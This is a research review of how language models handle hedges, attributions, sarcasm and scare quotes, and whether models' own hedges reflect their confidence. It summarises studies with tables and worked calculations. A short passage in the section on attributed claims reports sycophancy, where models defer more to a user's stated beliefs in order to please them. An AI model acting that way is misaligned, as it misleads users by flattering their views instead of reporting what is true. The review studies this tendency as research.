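GPT-4 made more errors on replies with quotation marks, even though the marks show that the words belong to someone else. It wrongly flagged 25.00% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, against 9.84% of those without. For hate speech the figures were 28.57% and 7.23%, but the first represents only two of seven replies, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Gligorić and colleagues point out that people who quote word for word tend to quote harsher language, which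 could by itself explain the errors.

These results are more than two years old, and no comparable test of a current chat model seems to have appeared. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) examines a similar problem in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, but it reports results only for much simpler classifiers. They had to separate 72 messages that use a slur from 72 that condemn its use, with the slur hidden. The best classifier recognised all 72 condemnations but mistook 14 of the abusive messages for condemnations. GPT-4 tends to make the opposite error, mistaking mention for use, so that error is not inevitable in automatic moderation.

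### Nineteen ways to make a false claim

A user can also hold back from a claim without rejecting it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how readily models accept false claims in 19 wordings. The wordings vary in four ways:

- **Form:** a statement, command, question or condition, for example.
- **Evidence:** an authority, another person's belief, or hearsay.
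- **Strength:** "definitely" or "might".
- **Tone:** seven options, including formal, sarcastic and the tone people use with small children.

Du and colleagues took 3,462 facts, replaced the true answer in each with a false one, and put every false claim into all 19 wordings. A model might read "Remember that London is the capital of France" and then answer, separately, whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. It followed the claim if it said no to Paris and yes to London, and kept to its own knowledge if it gave the reverse answers. The researchers ignored other combinations, as well as any fact that the model got wrong when it saw no claim at all. The score for each wording, the context-following rate, is

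answers that follow the claim / (answers that follow the claim + answers that keep to the model's knowledge).

They then ranked the wordings for each of 16 models, with up to about 30 billion parameters, and tested whether each wording's average rank differed from what shuffling would produce.

| Wording | Example | How persuasive, compared with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Remember that London is the capital of France. | More |
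| Authority | According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London. | More |
| Supposition | Suppose London is the capital of France. | More |
| Hearsay | I've heard that London is the capital of France. | No clear difference |
| Strong claim | The capital of France is definitely London. | No clear difference |
| Sarcasm | Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France. | No clear difference |
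| Another person's belief | My brother believes the capital of France is London. | Less |
| Weak claim | The capital of France might be London. | Less |
| Question | Isn't London the capital of France? | Less |

Formal, emotional and child-directed tones also ranked as more persuasive, and counterfactual conditions as less persuasive. So the models responded to "might" and to the mention of a brother. They did not clearly treat "I've heard that" differently, although someone who writes this also does not vouch for the claim.

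The sarcasm result is the most worrying one for research on scare quotes. A sarcastic speaker rejects the claim, so a model that understood the sarcasm should have followed this wording less than almost any other. The models may have missed the sarcasm, as models did in some older irony tests. The supposition result is not worrying, because a user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" wants the model to treat the premise as true.

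A ranking doesn't show how often each wording succeeded. "Might" could rank last even if a model followed claims about nine times in ten under every wording. The smallest instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model (one further trained to follow requests), with 1 billion parameters, followed nearly every claim whatever its wording. Larger Gemma and Llama models generally followed fewer false claims. In several groups of models, the differences between kinds of wording also grew with size, which suggests that larger models are more sensitive to how a user words a claim.

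A model can also easily pass this test without using the markers. Du and colleagues kept only facts that the model already knew, so it could reject the brother's belief about London from that knowledge alone. Markers matter more when the model has no other evidence. If a user writes that a colleague thinks Thursday's meeting might have moved to Friday, the model can judge how far to rely on the new date only from the wording.

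Attributing a claim to a brother may also weaken it for a reason unrelated to doubt. Models tend to agree with users to please them, which is called sycophancy, and here the belief is the brother's. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models deferred more to opinions in the first person than in the third. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports the same result from controlled experiments, along with much less sycophancy when users asked questions than when they didn't. "I think" could therefore have opposing effects on a model, since it weakens the claim but also makes clear that the user believes it.

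*BASIL* (2025) separates these effects by comparing the probability a model gives to a claim in three versions of the same problem: one that mentions nobody's belief, one in which a third party believes the claim, and one in which the user does. The probability can reasonably change between the first two versions, because another person's opinion is evidence. Any further change when the user holds the belief is a better measure of sycophancy.

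### "Someone said that"

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, isolated the effect of reporting by changing only a few words. Each item describes a scene in one sentence and asks how likely a further statement about it is to be true. In some versions, the model also reads news that human writers composed to make the statement more or less likely. The news begins with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The model answers with a percentage each time, in a separate conversation.

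Jhang's main measure is how far the news moves the answer in the intended direction, averaged over one supporting and one opposing sentence. Both movements start from the same initial percentage, which cancels out, so the measure is half the gap between the two final answers:

movement = (answer after supporting news − answer after opposing news) / 2.

Jhang tested 15 set-ups, each a model with a particular way of running it. News presented as something the model had "learned" moved its answer by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Presenting the same news as something reported reduced that shift by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. The reduction was not reliable for gpt-oss-120b or the small Qwen3.5-4B.

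| Model | Movement, "learned" | Movement, "someone said" | Answers that moved the wrong way, "learned" | Answers that moved the wrong way, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high reasoning effort) | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% | 22.1% |

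So models notice a report but mostly treat it like established fact. Whether that is a mistake depends on who "someone" is. People are usually right when they say a shop is closed, so it would be sensible to trust that report only slightly less than an established fact. Jhang has no human answers to the same questions, so the results can't show how much less the models should have trusted the reports.

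Movement in the wrong direction is harder to defend. Suppose that an agency will have to change its rules with 90% probability if a bill passed, and 10% if it failed. Before any news the bill is as likely to have passed as not, so the chance of new rules is 50%. If someone's report raises the probability that the bill passed to 80%, the chance of new rules becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The report moves the answer by 24 points, while knowing for certain that the bill passed would move it by 40. A less reliable speaker's report would move it less. But the answer could fall below 50% only if the report made it less likely that the bill passed, as a known liar's report might, or affected the chance of new rules in some other way.

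One scene shows two college football players in a game, and the opposing news is that the players are all ten years old. A Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters rated the original statement 80% likely without the news, 0% after "learning" it, and 100% when "someone said" it. Jhang suggests that the model dismissed the claim as incompatible with college football. That would justify returning to 80%, but it's hard to see why it would justify going higher. In another item, the news is that a child with a backpack is running away from home. Several models answered between 0% and 5% when they "learned" this, and between 60% and 85% when "someone said" it.

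Jhang proposes two explanations. People often add "someone said" when they doubt a claim, and models may have learned to treat the phrase as a sign of doubt. Alternatively, the model may reason about the conversation and why anyone would say such a thing, rather than about the scene.

The overall rise in wrong-way answers is weaker evidence for either explanation than it looks. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the increase from 9.2% to 11.7% is about six more answers out of 240. Models also give slightly different percentages when asked the same question twice. If a report shrinks the real movement but not this random variation, more answers will go the wrong way by chance. Chance is very unlikely to produce a swing from 0% to 100%, though, so at least a few models sometimes give a report too much weight.

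The experiment also omits plain assertions by the user, the most common case in a chat. "Here is something else you learned" presents the news as a known fact, whereas a user who writes "the players are ten" only asserts it. A third version with the plain sentence would show whether models treat a user's assertion more like a fact or more like a rumour.

### Putting a number on "possible"

Hedges vary in strength, so a model has to recognise how much a word like "probably" weakens a claim. An early study by Belém and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences saying that a speaker believed something to be likely, unlikely and so on, and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that the models' numbers in that study were broadly similar to people's, but that a model gave the same expression a higher number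 when the statement was true according to the model. People showed this bias too, though much less strongly.

A model's estimate of a speaker's confidence should not depend on how probable the model rates the claim. If a user writes that a colleague thinks it unlikely that the Earth is round, the model should estimate the colleague's confidence as low, even though it rates the claim itself as almost certain. A model that raises its estimate because the claim is probable is partly ignoring the word "unlikely".

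Petridis and colleagues removed that influence by giving 19 models the words alone. Each model converted 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into a number from 0 to 100, ten times each. The researchers compared the averages with pooled figures from 20 earlier studies of people.

The models as a group ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but they tended to give higher numbers, both for words such as "unlikely" and for words such as "likely". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. People split into two groups on this word, one answering near zero and the other near 50, so the average of 37 is a poor description of what they mean. A user who writes that it's possible the bill passed may mean that nobody can quite rule it out, or that it could go either way. A model that always interprets "possible"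 in the second way will overstate what some users claim.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used these words consistently. The model chose a word for a given number and then, in a separate conversation, converted that word back to a number. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Llama did worse than if it had always answered 50, which would give an average error of 25. The stronger models were therefore consistent in how they used these words, while a few small ones hardly were.

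Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent but didn't bring their answers closer to people's. It also caused an odd failure in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The prompt asked what a word meant, but in several trials with "certain" and "almost certain", the model instead estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt, including its quotation marks. In one trial it decided this was very unlikely and answered 1.

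A model can't distinguish doubt from politeness just by assigning a probability to a hedging word. A mathematician who writes "I think there may be a problem on page 3" could be almost certain of the error. A model that interprets "may" as a 40% probability would then underestimate the mathematician's confidence, even if 40% is what the word usually means.

### Adding a hedge to a statement

A hedge in a prompt can also change how a model answers, even if the prompt doesn't ask what the hedge means. Jhang, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) found that adding phrases such as "I'm sure" or "I've heard it's" to a question changed how often models answered correctly.

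*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) examined the effect on models' confidence. Its method takes several versions of a sentence with different answers, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each. The most probable version counts as the model's answer. The method then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and that version's share counts as the model's confidence.

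Kissling and colleagues then inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into every version, or began it with a phrase such as "I'm 25% confident that". If models treated these markers as people do, "possibly" should bring the versions closer together and "certainly" should push them further apart, because it is reasonable to say that someone possibly died in either country.

Most of the models had been overconfident, and "possibly" generally brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, as expected. But "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Percentages worked less reliably than "possibly", perhaps because sentences like "I'm 0% confident that he died in Iran" are rare in training data.

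The unusual wording may explain the effect of "certainly" on these two models at least as plausibly as the idea that they treat the word as a sign of doubt, as people sometimes do when a speaker insists too much. Biographies rarely say that somebody certainly died in a place, so adding "certainly" or "possibly" makes the sentence less like text the model has seen and may make the right answer harder to recall. In that case, unusual wording would also explain part of the effect of "possibly". Testing a neutral addition such as "as it happens" would help to separate the two explanations. No model in the study had more than 12 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

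### Finding hedges in a text

Researchers who study interviews or company reports often measure certainty by counting words, treating "absolutely" and "never" as signs of certainty and "perhaps" and "might" as hedges. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, compared this method with a small commercial language model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, on 85 interviews with four public commentators, including the investor Ray Dalio. The model labelled all 32,625 sentences as emphatic, hedged or neutral.

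The word list marked 547 of Dalio's sentences as highly certain. The model labelled 223 of these (40.8%) differently, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. Chen's examples show why the labels differ. Dalio says that he can be fairly confident of some things "but never absolutely totally confident", and the list counts "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. It also counts "certain" in "a certain body", where the word means "particular". When Dalio calls his measures "sort of clear", the list counts "clear" and misses "sort of".

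The model is clearly right in these cases, and a longer list wouldn't solve the problem. "Never" strengthens a claim in "it never fails" and weakens one in "never totally confident", so a program has to work out which words "never" applies to.

In a less clear example from Chen, Dalio says, "I think the technology war is the most important war", and adds that the winner will win almost everything. The model labelled the sentence as hedged, but "I think" can introduce a firm opinion, and calling something the most important war is hardly cautious. If the model treats every "I think" as a hedge, it has the same flaw as the word list, which counts a word as a hedge wherever it appears.

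Chen had no labels from human readers to settle such cases, so the 40.8% measures disagreement between two methods, not the error rate of either. As a check, Chen had GPT-5.4 label ten samples of 100 sentences each, then compared how strongly each model's labels linked negative content with hedging or emphasis, and found no significant difference. The models could still have disagreed about many individual sentences, because different labels can produce similar overall figures.

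The choice of method can change a study's conclusion. By word count, Dalio sounded more certain in the months when he spoke more negatively, with a correlation of 0.851, where 1 is a perfect match. With the model's labels, the correlation fell to 0.206, too weak to distinguish from chance with 21 months of data. Speakers seem to use words like "never" and "absolutely" more often when discussing grim subjects, whether or not they are certain.

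Chen's results make it likely that even a cheap model detects hedges better than a list does, at least in sentences with negation or softening words. However, the model was explicitly told to classify each sentence. A model that labels a user's "probably" correctly when asked might still leave it out when drafting a letter.

### One message, two mistakes

Suppose a user writes: 'My colleague says the "reform" probably passed last night. Draft a short note to our clients.' The message contains an attribution, a hedge and scare quotes, and a model could ignore or overinterpret any of them.

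| Marker | If the model ignores it | If the model gives it too much weight |
|---|---|---|
| "My colleague says" | The note announces the result as established fact. | The note warns clients about a false rumour. |
| "probably" | The note tells clients that the bill has definitely passed. | The note says that the bill is unlikely to have passed. |
| Quotation marks around "reform" | The note calls the bill a reform. | The note calls the bill a sham, or casts doubt on the vote. |

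In a sensible note, the model would write that the bill appears to have passed and that the firm will confirm the details. It would use "bill" rather than "reform", because the user, or perhaps the colleague, doubts that "reform" is the right word, and the clients may not share those doubts. The model might also suggest that the user check the official record before sending the note.

The same mistakes can appear in a model's estimate of whether the bill passed. Suppose the model would answer 50% with no news and 95% after seeing the official record. If it answers 95% after reading the user's message, it has ignored both the attribution to a colleague and the word "probably". If it answers 30%, it has treated mild evidence that the bill passed as evidence that it failed. Anything between 50% and 95% could be reasonable, depending on how reliable the colleague is and what they mean by "probably".

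An average over many messages can hide both mistakes. For example, ten reports might each move the answer by 20 points if they were established fact. One model discounts every report by 40% and moves its answer 12 points each time. Another treats eight of the reports as fact and moves its answer the full 20 points, but takes the other two as evidence against the claim and moves 20 points the wrong way. The second model handles every report badly, yet its average is also 12, because (8 × 20 − 2 × 20) / 10 = 12.

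The two mistakes also need different corrections. Telling a model to be more sceptical of second-hand claims would help if it tends to state rumours as fact, but could make things worse if it already takes a claim's being a rumour as evidence that it is false. Comparing a model's responses to messages that differ only in one marker would show which mistake it makes, whether that marker is an attribution, a hedge or a pair of quotation marks.

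## When a model hedges, is it less sure?

A model is often less sure when it hedges, but the link is loose. The same hedge can accompany near-certainty on one subject and roughly 50% confidence on another, and a model told to hedge will hedge even answers it would give every time it was asked.

All the evidence here concerns hedges, not scare quotes. The standard measure of confidence compares the claims a model makes when asked the same question repeatedly, so it can't detect a reservation about a word. For example, a model asked about a vote on a reform could put "reform" in scare quotes in one answer and not in the next, while making the same claim about the vote in both.

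### Measuring confidence with repeated answers

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently in separate conversations. Researchers use this variation to estimate the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how sure it is when judged by something other than its wording. For example, they count a model as sure if it names the same year twenty times in a row, but not if it names other years half the time.

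Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this idea into a score. They took a model's answer to a factual question and had the model answer the question 20 more times. A second model then decided which of the new answers contradicted the first. The confidence in the original answer is

1 − (contradicting answers / all new answers).

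Suppose a model says a reform passed in 1998. When it answers the same question 20 more times, 14 answers agree and six give another year. The model's confidence in 1998 is 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. The formula counts contradictions rather than differences because answers often vary only in detail. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in "Hawaii" in one conversation and in "Honolulu, Hawaii" in the next is not unsure of his birthplace.

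Yona and colleagues also scored how sure each answer sounds. They call this decisiveness and define it as the probability a reader would give the claim when judging only from the wording. A flat statement scores about 1, and "probably" scores about 0.7. For an answer that makes one claim, faithfulness is

1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

In the example, "It probably passed in 1998" scores a perfect 1 because the wording and the confidence are both 0.7. The flat answer, "It passed in 1998", scores 0.7. Needless hedging also lowers the score. If all 20 new answers had agreed, the hedged answer would have scored 0.7 and the flat answer 1.

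### Faithful and factual calibration

A model with perfect scores would have faithful calibration, which is agreement between the confidence its wording expresses and its intrinsic confidence. Factual calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and how often the answers are correct. (How sure readers take a model to be is a further quantity, which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) considers across languages.)

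The two kinds of calibration can conflict. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned from conspiracy websites and repeats one false theory every time anyone asks. Faithful calibration requires the model to state the theory flatly, while factual calibration requires it to hedge.

Most readers would prefer a model to hedge when one of its firm beliefs is false. The argument against requiring this is that the model has no reliable way to know which of those beliefs are false. If it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it can match its stated confidence to its average accuracy only by hedging every answer equally. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its factual calibration is perfect, but its hedges don't help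 anyone decide which answers to check. They regard errors that a model makes with real confidence as "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

They also say that a faithful "I am uncertain" should mean the model would be likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Few readers will understand it that way. Someone who reads that the reform probably passed in 1998 wants to know about the reform and cares little about what the model would say in another conversation.

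A faithful hedge therefore helps the reader only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be correct. The 2026 paper cites a study of 30 combinations of model and task, in which a confidence measure based on repeated answers had an average AUROC of 0.79. This means a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a faithful "probably" is a useful warning, but even a perfectly faithful model could state a wrong answer without hedging.

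### The first results

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested two GPT models and three Gemini models on questions about little-known films, books and people, and questions people had typed into a search engine. When the prompt asked only for a short answer, the models never hedged, although they were quite unsure of some answers.

The overall faithfulness scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. They weight ten bands of confidence equally, so a model can't score well just by being sure most of the time. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness then equals its confidence, which averages about 0.5 across the equally weighted bands.

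Asking the models to hedge when they were unsure helped only a little. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on the little-known facts and GPT-4 reached 0.63, but all other results were below 0.6. The request sometimes changed the answer as well as the wording. A model that had named Harold Pinter as the screenwriter of *The Dress* without hedging now said it was probably Alex van Warmerdam.

Even a score of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks. If a model's confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it could score 0.75 by attaching a fifty-fifty hedge to every answer, because 0.5 would be on average only 0.25 away from its confidence. Such hedges would be useless, so a good score means little unless hedges also vary with confidence. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so these figures are now mainly of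 historical interest.

### What repeated answers miss

The method misses false beliefs that a model repeats every time. It also depends on how randomly the model chooses its words, which developers can adjust with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so it would seem sure of everything.

Measuring confidence from repeated answers also takes a lot of computation, since each score requires about 20 extra answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that a measure of this kind was the most robust of those it compared, but lists the extra computation as a limitation.

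The problem is more basic with longer texts, such as the chains of reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Two chains for the same question may share hardly any steps. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) adapted the method by keeping the reasoning up to a given step and having the model continue from there ten times. They measure the model's confidence in that step as the share of continuations that agree with it.

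They compared this with two measures taken from inside the model. One uses the probabilities the model gave to candidate words as it wrote. The other also uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes those probabilities. Across whole chains of reasoning, the decisiveness of the wording had a correlation of 0.631 with confidence measured by word probabilities, but only 0.104 with confidence measured by repeated continuations. So a model's wording appears to follow its confidence fairly well or hardly at all, depending on the measure. Gani and colleagues point out that word probabilities track the surface wording of the text. If so, part of the higher correlation may come from comparing the wording with itself.

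They also compared two small models with versions trained on long chains of reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the Llama model's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 with this training, while its confidence, measured by word probabilities, rose slightly from 0.74 to 0.79. For the Qwen model, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58 and confidence from 0.91 to 0.82. The Qwen model's confidence did fall, but by much less than its wording suggested.

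This is the clearest evidence that a model can start to hedge more without becoming correspondingly less confident. However, the comparison relies on the two internal measures, and repeated continuations might have given a different result. A doubt expressed during reasoning may also have a different purpose from one in an answer. "Wait, this may be wrong" can lead the model to check its work, whether or not it is unsure of the step.

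### A model's own scale of hedges

Judging a model's hedges by how people interpret them may be too strict, since people disagree about what words like "possible" mean. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was nearly certain, a regular user could learn the habit and interpret the word correctly.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are at least consistent in this way. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences where it used that hedge, and called the result marker internal confidence:

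marker internal confidence = (sum of the model's confidence in each sentence with the hedge) / (number of those sentences).

In an example with invented numbers, a model answers questions about films and uses "probably" in four sentences. Its confidence in them, estimated from repeated answers, is 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, so the average for "probably" is 2.8 / 4 = 0.7. It uses "possibly" in three sentences, with confidences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, so the average for "possibly" is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6. The model is surer on average when it writes "probably", but it is surer of one "possibly" sentence than of three of the four "probably" sentences.

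The next step is to test how well these averages predict the model's confidence in new answers. In two new answers about films, the model writes "probably" with confidences of 0.8 and 0.5. The prediction of 0.7 is off by 0.1 and 0.2, an average within-task error of 0.15. In two answers to a science exam, the model writes "probably" with confidences of 1.0 and 0.9. The same prediction is off by 0.3 and 0.2, an average cross-task error of 0.25.

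Liu and Cohan calculated such errors for 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families on 11 datasets. The datasets included little-known facts, science exams, common misconceptions and answers the models had to check for mistakes. The prompt told the models to hedge, to use at most one hedge per sentence and to write no more than two or three sentences. Liu and Cohan switched reasoning off or, where that was impossible, kept it to a minimum.

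A small Gemini model extracted the hedges and merged variants such as "possible" and "possibly". Liu and Cohan discarded sentences with more than one hedge and ignored any hedge that a model used fewer than ten times. They treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker with its own average. To measure confidence, they collected 20 further answers, and another Gemini model judged whether each sentence was consistent with each one. Consistent answers counted as 1, inconsistent ones as 0 and unclear cases as 0.5.

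| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Spread of the hedges | Rank agreement, all sentences | Rank agreement, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
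| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The spread is the standard deviation of a model's hedge averages within a dataset, divided by their mean. A low spread means the model's confidence is much the same whichever hedge it uses. Rank agreement, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how consistently the hedges keep the same order of confidence across datasets.

### The same word on different subjects

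Someone who learned GPT-5's hedging habits on one task and applied them to another would misjudge its confidence by 0.26 on average, about a quarter of the scale. The averages for six Qwen3-32B hedges that Liu and Cohan picked at random show how this happens.

| Hedge | Little-known facts | Science exam | Checking answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
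| presumably | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| apparently | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Qwen3-32B's confidence was much higher when it wrote "possibly" in a science answer than when it wrote "probably" about a little-known film. Within each column, though, where the subject stays the same, its weaker hedges usually went with lower confidence, roughly as a human reader would expect. On each of the 11 datasets, either "might" or "possibly" had the lowest average confidence of these six hedges, although "might" also had the highest on one set of hard questions.

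Hedges track the model's confidence better on average than in single answers. On the little-known facts, the model's confidence in answers with "likely" had a standard deviation of 0.17, which is more than the difference between the averages for "likely" and "possibly". A reader can therefore infer little about the model's confidence from a single "likely".

Much of the difference between subjects follows their difficulty. For most models, the hedge averages were higher on datasets where the model got more answers right, with a correlation of 0.66 for Qwen3-32B and 0.63 for GPT-5. The hedges seem to express confidence relative to what is normal for the subject. People may well do the same, since a doctor's "probably" may imply different odds from a plumber's. Liu and Cohan didn't ask people the same questions, so the results can't show whether models are less consistent than human writers.

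### Hedges that mean nearly the same

Liu and Cohan write that the spread of the hedges is low, at 0.17 to 0.29. Their table contains three lower values, 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for each of the two Gemini 3 models. Correcting the range strengthens their conclusion, because the newest Gemini models distinguish least between hedges.

It also makes the Gemini results less impressive. Gemini-3.1-Pro has the lowest errors in the study, both within and across tasks, but low errors are easy to get when all hedges have nearly the same average confidence. If a model had a confidence of exactly 0.9 in every sentence, marker internal confidence would predict its confidence perfectly, but readers could learn nothing about its confidence from whether it wrote "possibly" or "almost certainly".

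Confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task, so Liu and Cohan reject the explanation that the models were sure of nearly everything. But a range depends only on the two most extreme answers. A model that was sure of 99 answers and completely unsure of one would have the same range as a model whose confidence was spread evenly.

They also write that larger models consistently had lower errors than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-5 is an exception, with an error of 0.26 across tasks compared with 0.19 for the smaller GPT-5-Mini.

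Most of the apparent stability in the order of hedges across datasets came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Qwen3-32B's rank agreement between datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included, but only 0.27 without them. Excluding those sentences lowered rank agreement for 11 of the 13 models, all except Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Chance probably explains part of the fall. When hedges have nearly equal averages, small errors can reorder them. With a standard deviation of 0.17, an average over ten sentences has a standard error of about 0.05, and the averages for "probably" and "likely" differ by only 0.03 on the little-known facts. The six hedges in the table keep a fairly steady order, so much of the reordering presumably comes from other expressions.

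Whether a sentence contains a hedge does not reliably show how sure the model is. On the science exam, Qwen3-32B's unhedged sentences had an average confidence of 0.99, so readers could ignore its choice of hedge and notice only whether there was one. On the same exam, though, GPT-5's unhedged sentences averaged 0.74, slightly below the 0.81 for those it hedged with "most likely".

Changing the prompt didn't help. Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence, which had made hedges more faithful by human standards in earlier work. The hedges became even more alike, with the spread for Llama 3.1 8B falling from 0.29 to 0.13. Other researchers have tried to fix the problem by training models instead.

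### Measuring the confidence behind a hedged sentence

The method could make hedges look less informative than they are. In the 2024 study, the judge first extracted the claim from each answer and then looked for contradictions. In Liu and Cohan's study, the judge received the whole sentence, including the hedge, and assessed whether it was consistent with another answer.

A hedge makes a sentence harder to contradict. "The film was written by Anne Rapp" conflicts with an answer that names Anne Meredith, but "The film might have been written by Anne Rapp" arguably doesn't. If the judge takes the hedge literally, the sentence receives a high confidence score because it is hedged. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, and the sentence received a confidence of 1.00. The model may have named Belgrade every time, or the judge may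 have treated the statement of uncertainty as compatible with any answer.

Liu and Cohan checked the judge against human labels for 300 examples, and it agreed with 98% of them. But the human annotators followed the same instructions as the judge, so they could have made the same mistake. Removing the hedge before each comparison would show whether they did.

The extraction of hedges is also imperfect. It counted "often" as a hedge when GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are often more hostile to algae, but "often" describes frequency there, and GPT-5 could be completely sure of the claim.

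### Measuring hedges by accuracy

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, a separate group, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), had already used almost the same design to study factual calibration. They defined the confidence of a hedge as the percentage of answers containing it that are correct. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 are correct, the confidence of "fairly certain" is 80%.

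The two definitions can give very different values. Suppose a model uses "probably" in ten answers, four of which are wrong, and would give the same answers every time it was asked. The marker internal confidence of "probably" is 1.0, but its accuracy is 60%. Accuracy is the better guide to how far a reader should trust the answers, because marker internal confidence measures only how consistently the model gives them.

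Liu and colleagues tested five open models and two from OpenAI on seven datasets. When they used a hedge's accuracy on some questions to predict its accuracy on others from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 8.17%. When they predicted its accuracy on a different dataset, the error was 17.73%. Calibration error is based on group averages, in which individual errors partly cancel out, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Liu and Cohan's 0.11 and 0.26, which measure the error for individual sentences.

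The study also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, which gave an average error of 16.60%. Within a dataset, hedges did better than percentages for six of the seven models. The exception was GPT-4o, whose error was 8.55% for hedges and 7.56% for percentages, although Liu and colleagues describe the advantage of hedges as consistent. Across datasets, hedges did worse than percentages for six of the seven models.

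Rank agreement between datasets was only 0.21 on average, close to what Liu and Cohan found for many models after excluding unhedged sentences. So two studies with different models, datasets and definitions of confidence both found that a hedge is a reasonable guide within one kind of task and a poor one elsewhere. The accuracy of each hedge varied less across datasets for stronger models, with a correlation of −0.88 between a model's overall accuracy and this variation, but seven models are too few for a firm conclusion.

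### Hedges and weak arguments

Many questions have no correct answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) studied how nine models defend their decisions in 200 moral dilemmas. After each decision, a judge model identified the type of argument and asked critical questions suited to that type. For example, if the argument was from consequences, the judge asked how likely those consequences were. The model being tested answered, and two judge models scored whether its claims adequately supported its conclusion.

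Each of the two judges scored 3,389 defences. Words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" appeared 13.4 times per thousand words in the defences that a judge rated as poorly grounded, and 8.8 times per thousand in the others. Phrases of personal doubt, such as "I think" or "unclear", appeared in 27.1% of the poorly grounded defences and 18.7% of the rest. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the weakest and strongest defences were about equally long.

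This could mean that models hedge when they have little support for their position, which would make hedges a useful warning sign. But Henselmans and colleagues did not measure the models' confidence, and three other explanations are possible.

The judges could see the hedges, so they may have scored some defences lower for being cautious. The difference may also partly reflect which models hedge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for 67.8% of the defences that failed on at least one criterion, and Claude hedged somewhat more than the other models did. Comparing strong and weak defences from the same model would remove that influence. The counts also come from a word list, which doesn't distinguish permission ("you may leave") from uncertainty ("it may rain").

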